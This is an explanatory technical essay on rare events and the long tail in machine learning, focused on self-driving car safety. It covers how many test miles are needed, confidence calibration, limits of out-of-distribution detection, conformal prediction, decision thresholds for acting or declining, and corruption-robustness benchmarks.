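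Some of this comes from how people assembled the picture collections. When a training picture raised accuracy on the picture paired with it by more than 40 percentage points, the two were almost always near-duplicates or from the same series of photographs. But more than 80 percent of the pairs had smaller effects, and most of those pairs showed similar-looking things from unrelated sources.

A larger gap in the evidence is that, of the 18,099 CIFAR-100 training pictures with a memorisation score above 0.25, at most 1,015 were shown to help classify a particular test picture. Under the theory, many memorised examples should be useless. A test set of 10,000 pictures is also too small to reveal most of the benefits, because it will usually contain no examples of a subgroup that accounts for one in 50,000 pictures.

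*An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) applied the test to language tasks, and *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, cites those results as support for the theory. The survey adds that memorising can hurt when many labels are wrong, and that it is unclear how closely the theoretical settings resemble typical datasets.

### Estimating what nobody has seen

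The unseen mass is the chance that the next case is of a kind never met before. It might seem impossible to estimate, since it concerns things missing from the records, but Alan Turing and I. J. Good found a simple way:

unseen mass ≈ (number of kinds seen exactly once) / (number of cases seen)

If a log of 1,000 unusual events contains 200 kinds that occur only once, about one in five of the next unusual events will be of a kind not yet in the log. In Feldman's example, 17 percent of the training examples are the only ones from their subgroups, so about 17 percent of new inputs come from subgroups with no training examples. For those inputs, a learner can only guess among ten classes and is wrong nine times in ten, so no learner can avoid an overall error of about 15 percent.

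For driving it is easier to count per mile. Suppose a certain kind of event happens at random r times per mile on average. The chance of not meeting it in T miles is exp(−rT), so kinds never met before turn up at a rate of

sum over all kinds of r × exp(−rT)

After T miles of driving, the expected number of kinds met exactly once is the sum of rT × exp(−rT) over all kinds, where r is the rate at which each kind occurs per mile. This sum is T times the expected number of new kinds per mile at that point, so dividing the number of kinds met once by the miles driven estimates how often new kinds now appear.

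### Two tails with the same total

Two cars can meet strange events at the same overall rate and still have very different prospects. Suppose a car meets something strange once every 1,000 miles and mishandles each kind of event only the first time, because engineers then fix the problem.

In a short-tailed world, there are 10,000 kinds of strange event and each occurs once per 10 million miles, so the total is one event per 1,000 miles. In a long-tailed world, 20 kinds each occur once per 100,000 miles, 200 kinds once per million, 2,000 once per 10 million, 20,000 once per 100 million, and 200,000 once per billion. Each of these five groups causes one event per 5,000 miles, so the total is also one per 1,000.

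| Miles driven so far | Miles between new kinds, short tail | Miles between new kinds, long tail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 1,100 | 1,500 |
| 10 million | 2,700 | 2,200 |
| 100 million | 22 million | 3,900 |
| 1 billion | practically none left | 14,000 |

Fixing failures as they appear works in the short-tailed world, where engineers have fixed nearly all 10,000 kinds of failure after 100 million miles. After the same distance in the long-tailed world, they have fixed about 34,000 kinds, but a new one still appears every 3,900 miles. The rate of new kinds falls to one per million miles after 69 million miles of driving in the short-tailed world and 5.3 billion in the long-tailed one.

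A developer can't reliably tell from early progress which world they are in. After a million miles the long-tailed world looks better, because its few common kinds have already been dealt with, and after 10 million miles the two look alike. A full log of those 10 million miles would help to tell them apart, because in the long-tailed world some kinds would have appeared a hundred times and others once. But the log couldn't show how far the tail extends beyond the rarest kinds met so far.

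Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about 30 years, bases a general argument on this difference. In a talk at a NASA workshop (2018), he compared two cars that each meet an unsafe surprise once per million miles. If there are 100 kinds of surprise, a billion miles of testing will show each about ten times, and with luck engineers will fix them all. If there are 100,000 kinds, the same testing will show only 1 percent of them, and fixing those will raise the distance between surprises from 1 million to 1.01 million miles. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), he concluded that driving, failing and fixing may never make a car safe enough if the tail is heavy. The car would also have to handle new situations and detect when it has met a surprise.

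Nobody has measured how long the real tail is. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman expects a long one mainly because ordinary things combine in so many ways. Just 30 circumstances that may each be present or absent give more than a billion combinations. For example, a person resting a hand on a fixed stop sign looks much like a road worker holding a stop sign on a pole. A self-driving car should stop at the fixed sign and then drive on, but it should wait at the worker's sign until the worker turns it round.

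Most combinations need no special treatment, so counting them overstates the problem. *What's Hard About Long Tails?*, a forum essay, makes the same argument from combinations but concedes that a real tail must end. In the long-tailed example, the rarest events happen once per billion miles, so a fleet that drove several times that far would encounter nearly all of them. How reassuring this is depends on how many miles the fleet has to drive and how much harm the remaining surprises do to people in the meantime.

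The arithmetic also assumes that events happen independently, but an event that is rare per mile can affect much of a fleet at once. *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?* describes a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 that left hundreds of Waymo's driverless taxis stalled across the city, months after the company had claimed 100 million miles of driverless travel.

### How far a car must drive to prove itself

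Engineers who can't list every rare failure might still show that failures are rare enough overall. Suppose a car fails at random an average of r times per mile. The chance of driving n miles without a failure is exp(−rn), which is about 5 percent when rn = 3. After n miles without a failure, a tester can therefore claim with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

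Koopman and Wagner (2016), in *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, used New York's taxis as a benchmark. The taxis drive about 941 million miles a year and had seven crashes with a death or serious injury in 2015, or one per 134 million miles. A driverless fleet would need to drive about 400 million miles without such a crash to show that it does at least as well. After 122.8 million miles without one, confidence that it does would be only 60 percent.

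The best-known estimates are those of Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND. They took the rates for American drivers in 2013 and asked how many miles would show three different things with 95 percent confidence:

| Claim to be shown | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77 per 100 million) | Reported crashes (190 per 100 million) |
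|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, if the test has no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The car's rate to within 20%, if it equals the human one | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate below the human one, if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover the 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover the 11 billion, the distance that gives the test an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement. If the car were only 5 percent safer than human drivers, the test would need 215 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers can't show their cars are safe through test driving alone.

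The 275-million-mile test is also hard to pass. A car exactly as safe as a human driver would average three deaths over that distance, so it would fail 95 percent of the time. A car twice as safe would still fail almost four times out of five.

Fleets have grown far beyond what Kalra and Paddock assumed, but deaths are so rare that their rate is still hard to measure. Even 100 million miles without a death would show only that the rate is below 3 per 100 million miles, a limit nearly three times the human rate. Developers also keep changing the software, so results from early miles don't strictly apply to the current version.

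In a mailing-list discussion of the RAND report, Bishop (2016) proposed counting crashes instead of deaths, because crashes are more frequent. About a million miles are enough for this, or 100 cars driving 10,000 miles each. He reasoned that seat belts and airbags will keep most crashes from becoming fatal whoever is driving. His argument assumes that a software driver's crashes are no more deadly than a person's. The long tail of rare cases makes that assumption uncertain, since a car might avoid the minor collisions that dominate crash counts and still cause a terrible crash in a situation it has never encountered.

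*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a later post on the same list, objects that Kalra and Paddock ignore everything known about a car except its mileage. It asks instead how much a car's mileage should raise the confidence engineers already have in it. Suppose they think it 90 percent likely that the car's death rate is a tenth of the human one, and 10 percent likely that it is ten times the human one. Ten million miles without a death would raise their confidence in the lower rate from 90 to 96 percent. If they had started at 50 percent, it would reach only 75 percent. As the post concedes, strong claims remain hard to prove, and the result depends heavily on engineers' initial confidence.

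The targets in formal safety standards are even harder to demonstrate. Lohn puts the strictest level for car systems at roughly one failure in 100 million hours. By the rule of three, showing this would take 300 million hours without a failure. Standards allow designers to meet this level with two less reliable components if the components are independent. If each fails once in 10,000 uses, both fail at once only once in 100 million. But two detectors whose training data lacked the same rare object are likely to miss it together.

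### Rare events in the training signal

Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, explain why a network may barely learn from a rare event even when it is in the training data. Each training step averages the weight changes computed from individual examples. Liu and Feng assume that the changes from ordinary scenes cancel out on average and that only critical scenes, such as crashes and near misses, carry information about safety. The ordinary scenes still add random noise to the average.

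If each of a million ordinary scenes pushes a weight up or down by 1 at random, the pushes typically add up to about 1,000 in one direction or the other. One critical scene that pushes the weight up by 1 is therefore almost impossible to detect in the total.

Liu and Feng prove more generally that if critical scenes make up a fraction ρ of the data, the variance of the averaged change is at least 1/ρ times what it would be if training ignored the ordinary scenes. If ρ is one in a million, training would need roughly a million times as much data for the same precision. They contrast this with research on unbalanced image collections, where common classes typically outnumber rare ones by about 100 to 1.

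The proof also assumes that ordinary scenes produce changes to the network's weights as large as those from critical scenes. Liu and Feng consider this plausible early in training, when the weights are still random. A network that already handles ordinary scenes well gets only small corrections from them, so the penalty should shrink later in training. Their theorem therefore supports the claim that plain averaging wastes data more strongly than the claim that rare events are a million times harder to learn.

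It also suggests training mainly on the critical scenes, but these are hard to pick out. Liu and Feng say crashes alone aren't enough, because the network also has to learn from near misses in which the car did the right thing, and much of the recording before a crash may contain nothing critical. And if one scene in a million is critical, a detector that wrongly flags one ordinary scene in 10,000 will still raise about 100 false alarms for every critical scene.

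### Ways to shorten the tail

Simulation lets developers practice with events that are too rare to wait for. Waymo (2016) described how its early methods took scenes from the road or the test track and varied them, for instance by making a pedestrian taller or having the person step out at a different angle. One scene could yield hundreds or thousands of versions. This works well for kinds of event that somebody has already met or imagined, but it can't supply the ones that nobody has thought of, which make up the unseen mass.

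Some simulators try to generate unfamiliar behaviour from a general model of road users. Sarkar and Czarnecki (2019), in *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles*, built one that assumes people pursue sensible aims with limited attention and foresight. They tested it on a large set of recorded traffic and used it to estimate the probability of rare events and generate new situations. The approach also assumes that dangerous behaviour comes from the same decision process as the everyday behaviour in the recordings, which is less plausible when, for example, a driver has fainted.

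A simulator can help find failures even if it produces them at the wrong frequency, but using it to prove safety requires the right frequencies too. Liu and Feng point out that for behaviour with a probability of one in a million, even a tiny absolute error matters. They also report that most methods for simulating rare events could handle only short scenes with a few road users.

Developers can also search for rare cases deliberately. Mobileye, a maker of driving systems, describes a process that starts from a weakness, such as low confidence about oddly shaped or half-hidden objects on the road. Its software generates a possible explanation, searches the company's recordings for similar scenes and adds them to the training data. If the recordings contain only a handful of examples, a second program generates more. This is the company's own account, but the principle is sound if the recordings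 contain the rare cases and something prompts a search for them. A fleet of customers' cars that recorded 10 billion miles would encounter nearly every kind of rare case in the long-tailed example, and a new kind would then appear only every 110 million miles. However, a case that the software handled wrongly but with full confidence might never trigger a search.

The most ambitious reply is that software doesn't need to be trained on every kind of case, because it can generalise from related ones. One developer told Tech Brew (2026) that learning to drive by rote takes hundreds of millions of miles, while a system that reasons about how people behave needs far fewer. This contradicts Feldman's assumption that a learner can't use what it knows about one subgroup to predict another.

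Generalisation reduces the unseen mass just as extra mileage does. Suppose the kinds in the long-tailed example come in families of ten equally frequent members, and fixing one member fixes them all. Missing a whole family in 100 million miles is as likely as missing a single kind in a billion miles, so a new failure appears every 14,000 miles instead of every 3,900. With families of 100, a new failure appears every 110 million miles. A moderate ability to generalise could therefore be enough to make the long tail manageable.

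The cases in a family must call for related responses, though, and the network must treat them as related. The two stop signs, for example, look similar but call for different behaviour. In Feldman and Zhang's test, most of the affected pictures depended on a single training picture, which suggests that families are small, at least for networks of that period trained on only one collection. Koopman adds that retraining on a known failure sometimes doesn't fix even that failure. He suspects this is because some newer cars use one large network for everything from camera to steering, which makes a recurring error hard to trace.

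Koopman doubts that any of this will solve the problem of rare cases soon. In his view, the industry actually handles them by having remote staff assist driverless taxis. The staff can help only if the car alerts them in time, and he warns that learned systems tend to be overconfident in the situations they have learned least about.

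## What a confidence score guarantees and when to act on it

A driverless car can request help only if something indicates that its answer is doubtful, which in most systems is the confidence score. A softmax output isn't automatically the probability that an answer is right, but developers can check how closely the two match and adjust the scores if they don't. The adjusted scores are guaranteed to match accuracy only on average, which is enough for some decisions but far too weak for others.

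### Measuring calibration

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, call a classifier perfectly calibrated if, for every value p between 0 and 1,

P(the answer is right, given a confidence score of p) = p

Of 100 answers with a score of 0.8, about 80 should then be right. Nobody can check this for every p separately, because very few answers share exactly the same score. Developers therefore sort the answers on a test set into bins by score, and compare the average score in each bin with the share of answers that were right. The expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

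ECE = sum over bins of (answers in the bin / all answers) × |share right − average score|

For example, suppose a classifier gives 1,000 answers:

| Score | Answers | Average score | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 600 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.05 |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 250 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 150 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.03 |

The ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.25 × 0.09 + 0.15 × 0.03 = 0.057, so the scores are off by about 6 percentage points on average. For high-risk uses, Guo and colleagues also define a maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin (0.09 here).

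Temperature scaling is a simple way to correct the scores. It divides all the raw scores by the same number T before softmax. Developers choose T using data they kept out of training. In the cat photograph with raw scores of 3.2, 5.1 and −1.7, setting T = 2 lowers the highest output from 0.87 to 0.70. The order of the classes stays the same, so the classifier still gives the same wrong answer. Guo and colleagues assume that the data used to choose T come from the same distribution as the later inputs.

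*Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) points out that errors in opposite directions can cancel within a bin, so the measure can miss them. If half the answers in a bin have a score of 0.91 and are right 99 percent of the time, and the other half have a score of 0.99 and are right 91 percent of the time, the bin's gap is zero.

*Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, a survey by Gopalan and Hu (2025), shows that a tiny change in forecasts can make the expected calibration error (ECE) jump. In its example, two kinds of day are equally common, one always rainy and one always dry. A forecaster who gives a 0.5 chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated. Changing the forecasts to 0.501 for the rainy days and 0.499 for the dry ones makes them slightly better, yet it raises the exact ECE from 0 to 0.499. With bins of equal width, the result depends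 on whether the number of bins is odd or even, because an even number puts a boundary at 0.5 and separates the two forecasts. The survey describes smoother measures that avoid such jumps, but no existing measure has all the properties Gopalan and Hu want.

The forecaster who always gives 0.5 also shows that a calibrated score can be uninformative. A screening program that gave every patient the disease's average frequency would be perfectly calibrated but of no use to a doctor.

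### Right on average and wrong on the rare frames

Suppose a car's classifier gives a score of 0.99 to each of 10,000 frames. Of these, 9,900 show ordinary scenes, and it gets 9,880 of them right. The other 100 show something rare, and it gets 20 of them right. In total, it is right on 9,900 frames, or 99 percent, which matches its score. Its calibration error is zero, but it is wrong on 80 percent of the rare frames, which account for 80 of its 100 errors.

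A correction that uses only the score can't fix this, because all 10,000 frames have the same score. More test data of the same kind wouldn't reveal the problem unless someone analyzed the rare frames separately.

The calibration also depends on the mix of common and rare scenes. If the car moves to a district where rare scenes make up 10 percent of these frames instead of 1 percent, the share of right answers falls to about 92 percent. The classifier is no worse at either kind of scene, but its score of 0.99 is now far too high.

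Gopalan and Hu give a medical example in which a risk score is calibrated for the population but not for the few patients with a certain medical history. One remedy is multicalibration, which requires the scores to be calibrated within each of a chosen collection of subgroups. In the car example, the ordinary frames would have to score about 0.998 and the rare ones 0.20. This guarantee is much stronger, but developers must choose the subgroups and have labelled examples from them. They can do this for night, rain or wheelchair users, but not for a kind of scene that nobody has met or thought of.

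### Confidence far from the training data

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that, for a large class of networks, confidence scores rise when an input moves far away from the training data. A ReLU network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions and is linear within each. Multiplying an input by larger and larger numbers moves it outward in a straight line, and because the number of regions is finite, it eventually enters one that it never leaves. There, each raw score changes at a constant rate, so the gap between the fastest-growing score and the others keeps widening, which raises the confidence score.

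Suppose the raw scores of two classes grow by 0.03 and 0.01 per unit of distance. At a distance of 100, the gap between them is 2 and the confidence is 0.88. At 500, the gap is 10 and the confidence is 0.99995. Softmax confidence approaches 1 in this way for almost every starting input, provided no two classes have identical weights in the region, which Hein and colleagues consider a very mild condition. Temperature scaling doesn't help, because dividing the scores by T only means the input has to go T times as far to reach the same confidence. Rejecting low-confidence answers doesn't help either, since these answers have high confidence.

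The theorem applies only to inputs that can grow without limit, and pixel values have a maximum. Hein and colleagues therefore say that their theorem doesn't apply directly to images, although networks can still be very confident about images unlike any in their training data.

Not every classifier is overconfident far from its training data. In a radial basis function network, each training example contributes less to the raw scores the farther it is from the input. Far from all the examples, the raw scores approach zero, so each of the K classes gets a confidence of about 1/K. For ordinary networks, Hein and colleagues propose extra training that penalizes confident answers on noise images and slightly altered versions of them. They report that this also lowered confidence on some unrelated photographs. But a scooter rider looks much more like a pedestrian than like noise, so there is less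 reason to expect this training to help with scooter riders.

### Why no detector can recognise everything unfamiliar

Developers can also add a separate detector that flags out-of-distribution inputs, so that the classifier answers only for the rest. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), which extends *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Fang, Li and colleagues study when such a detector can be learned from familiar inputs alone. They call detection learnable if some training method gets arbitrarily close to the best available detector as the number of examples grows, for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar inputs under consideration.

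If familiar and unfamiliar inputs can occur in every combination, detecting the unfamiliar ones isn't learnable, because some inputs could be either. A distant grey shape may be a pedestrian, whom the detector should accept, or a type of scooter rider missing from the training data, whom it should flag. If both produce the same pixels, the best choice depends on how common such riders are, which the training data don't show.

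Fang and colleagues then assume that familiar and unfamiliar inputs never coincide. Even so, detection is not learnable if there are infinitely many possible inputs and the detector's flexibility is limited in a technical sense that covers ordinary networks of fixed size. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) shows that detection is still not learnable with unlimited flexibility. Any finite set of examples leaves gaps, and an input that falls in one may be of a familiar kind that the examples happened to miss, or it may be new.

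Digital pictures are finite in number, which removes one of the formal obstacles, but this doesn't help in practice. There are 256^150,528 possible colour pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, a number with more than 362,000 digits, and no training set covers a noticeable share of them.

Extra assumptions about the inputs can make it possible to detect unfamiliar ones. Garov and Chaudhuri prove this when every unfamiliar input is more than some known distance τ from every familiar one. A detector can then accept any input within τ of a training example and flag the rest. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and it raises fewer false alarms as the training examples cover more of the familiar region. Detection is also learnable if familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't coincide and either group has a sufficiently smooth probability density.

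These assumptions are plausible for inputs that differ a lot from the training data, such as an X-ray sent to a classifier of street scenes. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may do well on benchmarks because the benchmarks satisfy assumptions like these. The assumptions are least plausible for an unfamiliar object that closely resembles a familiar one, which may be the more dangerous case on a road. Fang and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't expect one detector to work everywhere.

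### Sets of answers with a guarantee

Conformal prediction returns a set of classes instead of a single guess. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (Zhou, Fathony and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure. Developers take labelled examples that the classifier didn't train on and compute a value for how badly the right class fits each one, for instance 1 minus the softmax output for that class. With 999 examples and a target of 90 percent, they use the 900th smallest value as a threshold. For a new input, the set contains every class whose value is no higher than the threshold.

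If the new input comes from the same source as the 999 examples, its misfit is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking. It therefore has at least a 90 percent chance of being among the lowest 900, in which case the set contains the right class. This guarantee holds for any classifier, although a bad one will produce large sets. The only assumption is exchangeability, which means that the order of the examples and the new input carries no information. This assumption fails when the city, season or camera changes.

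The guarantee again holds only on average. Zhou and colleagues imagine a classifier that has memorised 90 percent of the population and fails on everyone else. Its prediction sets can meet a 90 percent target while missing the right answer for everyone it hasn't memorised. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose predictions are right for 95 percent of patients overall but for none of those under 25.

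A guarantee for each individual input would solve this, but it is impossible without further assumptions. Barber and colleagues cite a proof that, when inputs vary continuously, any method with such a guarantee must give predicted ranges of infinite average length. They then consider a weaker guarantee that covers every group making up at least a fraction δ of the population. They show that if the permitted error rate within each group is α, no method does essentially better than the crude solution of lowering the overall error rate to α × δ. For the sets to be right 95 percent of the time in every group that makes up at least one in 1,000 of the population, this solution requires them to be right 99.995 percent of the time overall. With fewer than 19,999 examples, the standard procedure can only do this by listing every class.

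Developers can get a guarantee for a group chosen in advance, such as night-time pictures, by running the procedure separately on that group. Nineteen examples are enough for a 95 percent guarantee, though the prediction sets may be large. But the system must be able to tell which group an input belongs to. That is easy for night-time pictures but hard for pictures with a wheelchair user, since failing to recognise the wheelchair may be the problem in the first place.

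Zhou and colleagues form the groups with an "audit model", which learns from a small set of recent labelled cases to predict where the classifier will be wrong. Their guarantee weakens when the audit model puts cases in the wrong group, and it weakens most for small groups. If the unreliable cases make up 1 percent of inputs and the audit model misplaces 0.5 percent of all inputs, a 90 percent guarantee for the unreliable cases drops to 35 percent.

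### From a score to an action

Even when a system's probabilities are perfect, the right action also depends on how much harm each mistake would do. Under the expected-cost rule, the system multiplies the harm of each outcome by its probability, adds up the results for each action, and picks the action with the lowest total.

Gopalan and Hu use the example of an umbrella. Carrying it on a dry day costs 0.1, and getting wet without it costs 0.9. With a probability of rain p, carrying it costs 0.1 × (1 − p) on average and leaving it at home costs 0.9 × p. The two are equal at p = 0.1, so it makes sense to carry the umbrella even when the chance of rain is only 10 percent and the most likely guess is "dry". In general, if a needless precaution costs a and a missed one costs b, the precaution is worthwhile when

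p ≥ a / (a + b)

Acting on the most likely guess amounts to using a threshold of one half, which is right only if both mistakes cost the same.

Suppose a car's classifier gives an obstacle a 97 percent probability of being a plastic bag and a 3 percent probability of being a child. Needless braking does 1 unit of harm and hitting a child does 10,000. These figures are illustrative and assume that braking prevents the collision. Braking has an expected harm of 0.97 × 1 = 0.97, and driving on has an expected harm of 0.03 × 10,000 = 300. The car should brake, although a bag is far more likely. By the formula, braking is right whenever the probability of a child exceeds 1/10,001, or about 1 in 10,000.

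Gopalan and Hu prove that if a model's probabilities are perfectly calibrated, treating them as true gives the best average result of any rule that uses only those probabilities. The car needs a calibrated probability for "child", but developers usually check calibration only for the top guess. If 97 percent of such "bag" answers are right, the remaining 3 percent could all be cardboard boxes or all be children.

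### How much evidence a tiny probability needs

The car should drive on only if there is good reason to believe that the probability of a child being present is below 1 in 10,000. A score of 0.0001 isn't enough by itself, since somebody has to check how often a child is present when the software gives that score. By the rule of three, showing with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 comparable frames with no child in any of them. If one frame does contain a child, it takes about 47,000.

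Frames are comparable only if they have similar scores and come from separate encounters, because 300 consecutive frames of one bag are hardly more informative than one frame. They must also come from the same mix of scenes that the car will meet. We can learn very little about children in carnival costumes from 30,000 frames that don't include one.

The usual calibration measures are too coarse to help decide when to act on a score. If the score for "child" is 0.0001 and the true rate is 0.003, the gap is only 0.0029, which would count as an excellent calibration error. But driving on has an expected loss of 30, against about 1 for braking. Gopalan and Hu show that if losses range from 0 to 1, trusting imperfect scores adds at most twice the expected calibration error (ECE) to the average loss. If losses range up to 10,000, the bound is 10,000 times higher, so even an ECE of 0.001 allows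 an average added loss of 20 per decision.

### Rare targets and false alarms

When what a system looks for is extremely rare, most of its alarms will be false even if it seldom errs. Suppose a security system checks video clips for guns. One clip in a million shows a real gun, and the system raises a false alarm on 0.1 percent of harmless clips. In a million clips, it will raise about 1,000 false alarms and at most one correct alarm.

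If a developer tested the same system on equal numbers of clips with and without guns, and it detected every gun, 99.9 percent of its alarms would be true in the test, compared with about 0.1 percent in service. Scores calibrated on the test clips would be too high by the same factor, about a thousand. Developers can correct the scores if they know how rare guns are in service, and if guns and harmless objects look the same there as in the test.

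For half of the alarms to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in a million. By the rule of three, confirming such a rate would take 3 million harmless clips without a false alarm. Requiring two such detectors to agree would achieve that rate only if their errors were independent.

The alarms are still useful. A one-in-1,000 chance of a gun is a thousand times the usual chance, which easily justifies having a person look at the clip, but not sending armed police to a school before anyone has looked. At 30 seconds per clip, reviewers spend a little over eight hours for each real gun.

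### When to decline to answer

A system can also decline to answer. Chow (1957), working on machines that read printed characters, assigned separate weights to errors, correct answers and declining to answer. The rule now known as Chow's rule dates from 1970 and covers the simplest case, where a correct answer has a loss of 0, any error has a loss of 1 and declining has a loss of c. If the most likely class has probability p, answering has an expected loss of 1 − p, so the system should answer if p is greater than 1 − c and decline otherwise.

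With c = 0.2, the system answers when p exceeds 0.8. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the decision is the same whether p is 0.88 or 0.96, so a system only needs to determine whether p is above the threshold. With two classes, p is never below one half, so the system should always answer if c is greater than one half.

*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule is optimal only if the probabilities are correct, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. A survey, *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), warns against using the rule with confidence scores estimated from data. Nearly all systems get their scores this way. Separate thresholds can help if the scores for one class are systematically too high, but not with the 80 wrong answers on rare frames, because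 those have the same 0.99 score as thousands of right ones.

The rule also gives every error the same weight. With c = 0.05, a car would accept the answer "bag" at 97 percent confidence and drive on. Comparing the expected losses of all the actions, including handing over, is safer. If handing over has an expected loss of 0.5, it is better than braking (0.97) or driving on (300). If its expected loss is 5, the car should brake.

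### A safe fallback and the time to use it

Whether the software should act on an uncertain result or decline to depends on what happens if it declines. Guo and colleagues suggest that a car should rely more on its other sensors when its camera's results are uncertain, and that a diagnosis program should pass uncertain cases to a doctor. If a scan can wait until the afternoon, passing it on takes a few minutes of a radiologist's time.

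Abstention also reduces errors only if the radiologist does better than the program on the cases handed over, which may be hard for both. Suppose a program hands over 500 of 10,000 scans and would have misread 100 of those 500. Abstention prevents 80 errors if the radiologist misreads 20 of the 500, but it only adds delay if the radiologist also misreads 100.

A moving car may not have time to hand control to a passenger. At 54 kilometres per hour it covers 15 metres each second, so it reaches an obstacle 40 metres ahead in 2.7 seconds. If the passenger needs five seconds to look up, understand the scene and take the wheel, the car will have travelled 75 metres. Handing over is then as harmful as a collision, whatever the confidence score. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states Chow's rule with a cost that varies from one input to the next. This fits the situation better than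 a fixed c, because handing over the same doubtful answer does little harm in a parked car and great harm at speed.

Braking is the natural fallback for a car because it needs no one's attention, but it works only where stopping is safe. A car that stops on a level crossing or just in front of a lorry may avoid one danger but creates another. Stopping can also fail as a fallback when many cars in a fleet do it at once, as Waymo's stalled taxis in San Francisco showed.

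## Experiments that alter the input

How often a system needs a fallback depends on how often ordinary changes to its input cause errors. To measure this, researchers run a classifier on labeled pictures, alter the pictures in a way that doesn't change the correct labels, and run it again. Since both runs use the same underlying pictures, labels and weights, any loss of accuracy comes from the alteration.

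The result also depends on how the researchers score the classifier. Suppose they make ten foggy versions of each of 100 pictures, and the classifier misreads exactly one version of every picture. Its average accuracy in fog is 90 percent. Its worst-case accuracy, the share of pictures for which it gets all ten versions right, is zero. The researchers could also count how often the answer changes from one version to the next. They don't need labels for this, but the count includes changes from one wrong answer to another.

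### ImageNet-C and its error score

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built ImageNet-C to measure average accuracy on altered pictures. Its 15 corruptions imitate things that happen to real pictures. Gaussian noise represents poor light, impulse noise represents bit errors, zoom blur represents a camera moving quickly towards an object, and frost represents ice on the lens. The others are shot noise, defocus, motion blur, frosted glass, snow, fog, brightness, contrast, stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression. Each corruption has five severities, so every picture has 75 altered versions. They ask developers not to train on these corruptions, because they want to measure how a network handles changes it wasn't trained on.

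Some corruptions are harder than others, so the benchmark compares each network with AlexNet. For each corruption, the researchers add up the network's error rates at the five severities and divide by AlexNet's total:

corruption error = (E_1 + E_2 + … + E_5) / (A_1 + A_2 + … + A_5)

E_s is the network's error rate at severity s, and A_s is AlexNet's. The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average over all 15 corruptions, in percent. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and a lower score is better.

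ResNet-50, which researchers still use for comparison, had a better score of 76.7, but a network can lower its score just by getting better at clean pictures. For example, if the five error rates for one corruption added up to 300 percentage points for ResNet-50 and 400 for AlexNet, ResNet-50's corruption error would be 75 percent. On clean pictures, ResNet-50 errs 23.9 percent of the time and AlexNet 43.5 percent. Subtracting each network's clean error rate from each of its five rates would leave 180.5 points for ResNet-50 and 182.5 for AlexNet, so the corruption would do almost the same damage to both. When Hendrycks and Dietterich made this correction with the real figures, they found a negligible change in robustness from AlexNet to ResNet.

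Networks have improved since then. *Suppress and Diversify* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 53.6 for a newer network, ConvNeXt-base. *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports that a standard ResNet-50 gets 39.2 percent of ImageNet-C pictures right, so it is wrong on about 61 percent. On that basis, a score of 53.6 corresponds to errors on very roughly 42 percent of the corrupted pictures, compared with 16 percent of the clean ones. By this estimate, the gap in error rates between clean and corrupted pictures has shrunk from about 37 to 26 percentage points, which is still large.

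Corruption names can be misleading. Two benchmarks may both include "Gaussian blur" but compute it differently and use different severity scales. A network that handles the blur in one benchmark may still fail on blur caused by camera shake or poor focus.

### Pictures shifted by one pixel

Much smaller changes can also alter the answer. In *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, Azulay and Weiss (2018) moved each of 1,000 random ImageNet pictures by a single pixel, which people can't notice. In the version of the experiment closest to the networks' training, they cut a random square out of each picture, resized it to fit the network, and then moved the square by one pixel. The networks' top guesses changed for between 5 and 14 percent of the pictures. Two copies of ResNet-50 from different software libraries gave results of 6 and 14 percent.

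When each picture was shrunk and placed on a black background, a one-pixel shift changed the guess for 11 to 29 percent of the pictures. Networks rarely see such pictures in training, so these rates are weaker evidence about ordinary use. The rates of 5 to 14 percent for squares cut out of the pictures are harder to dismiss, because the networks had trained on squares cut out in the same way.

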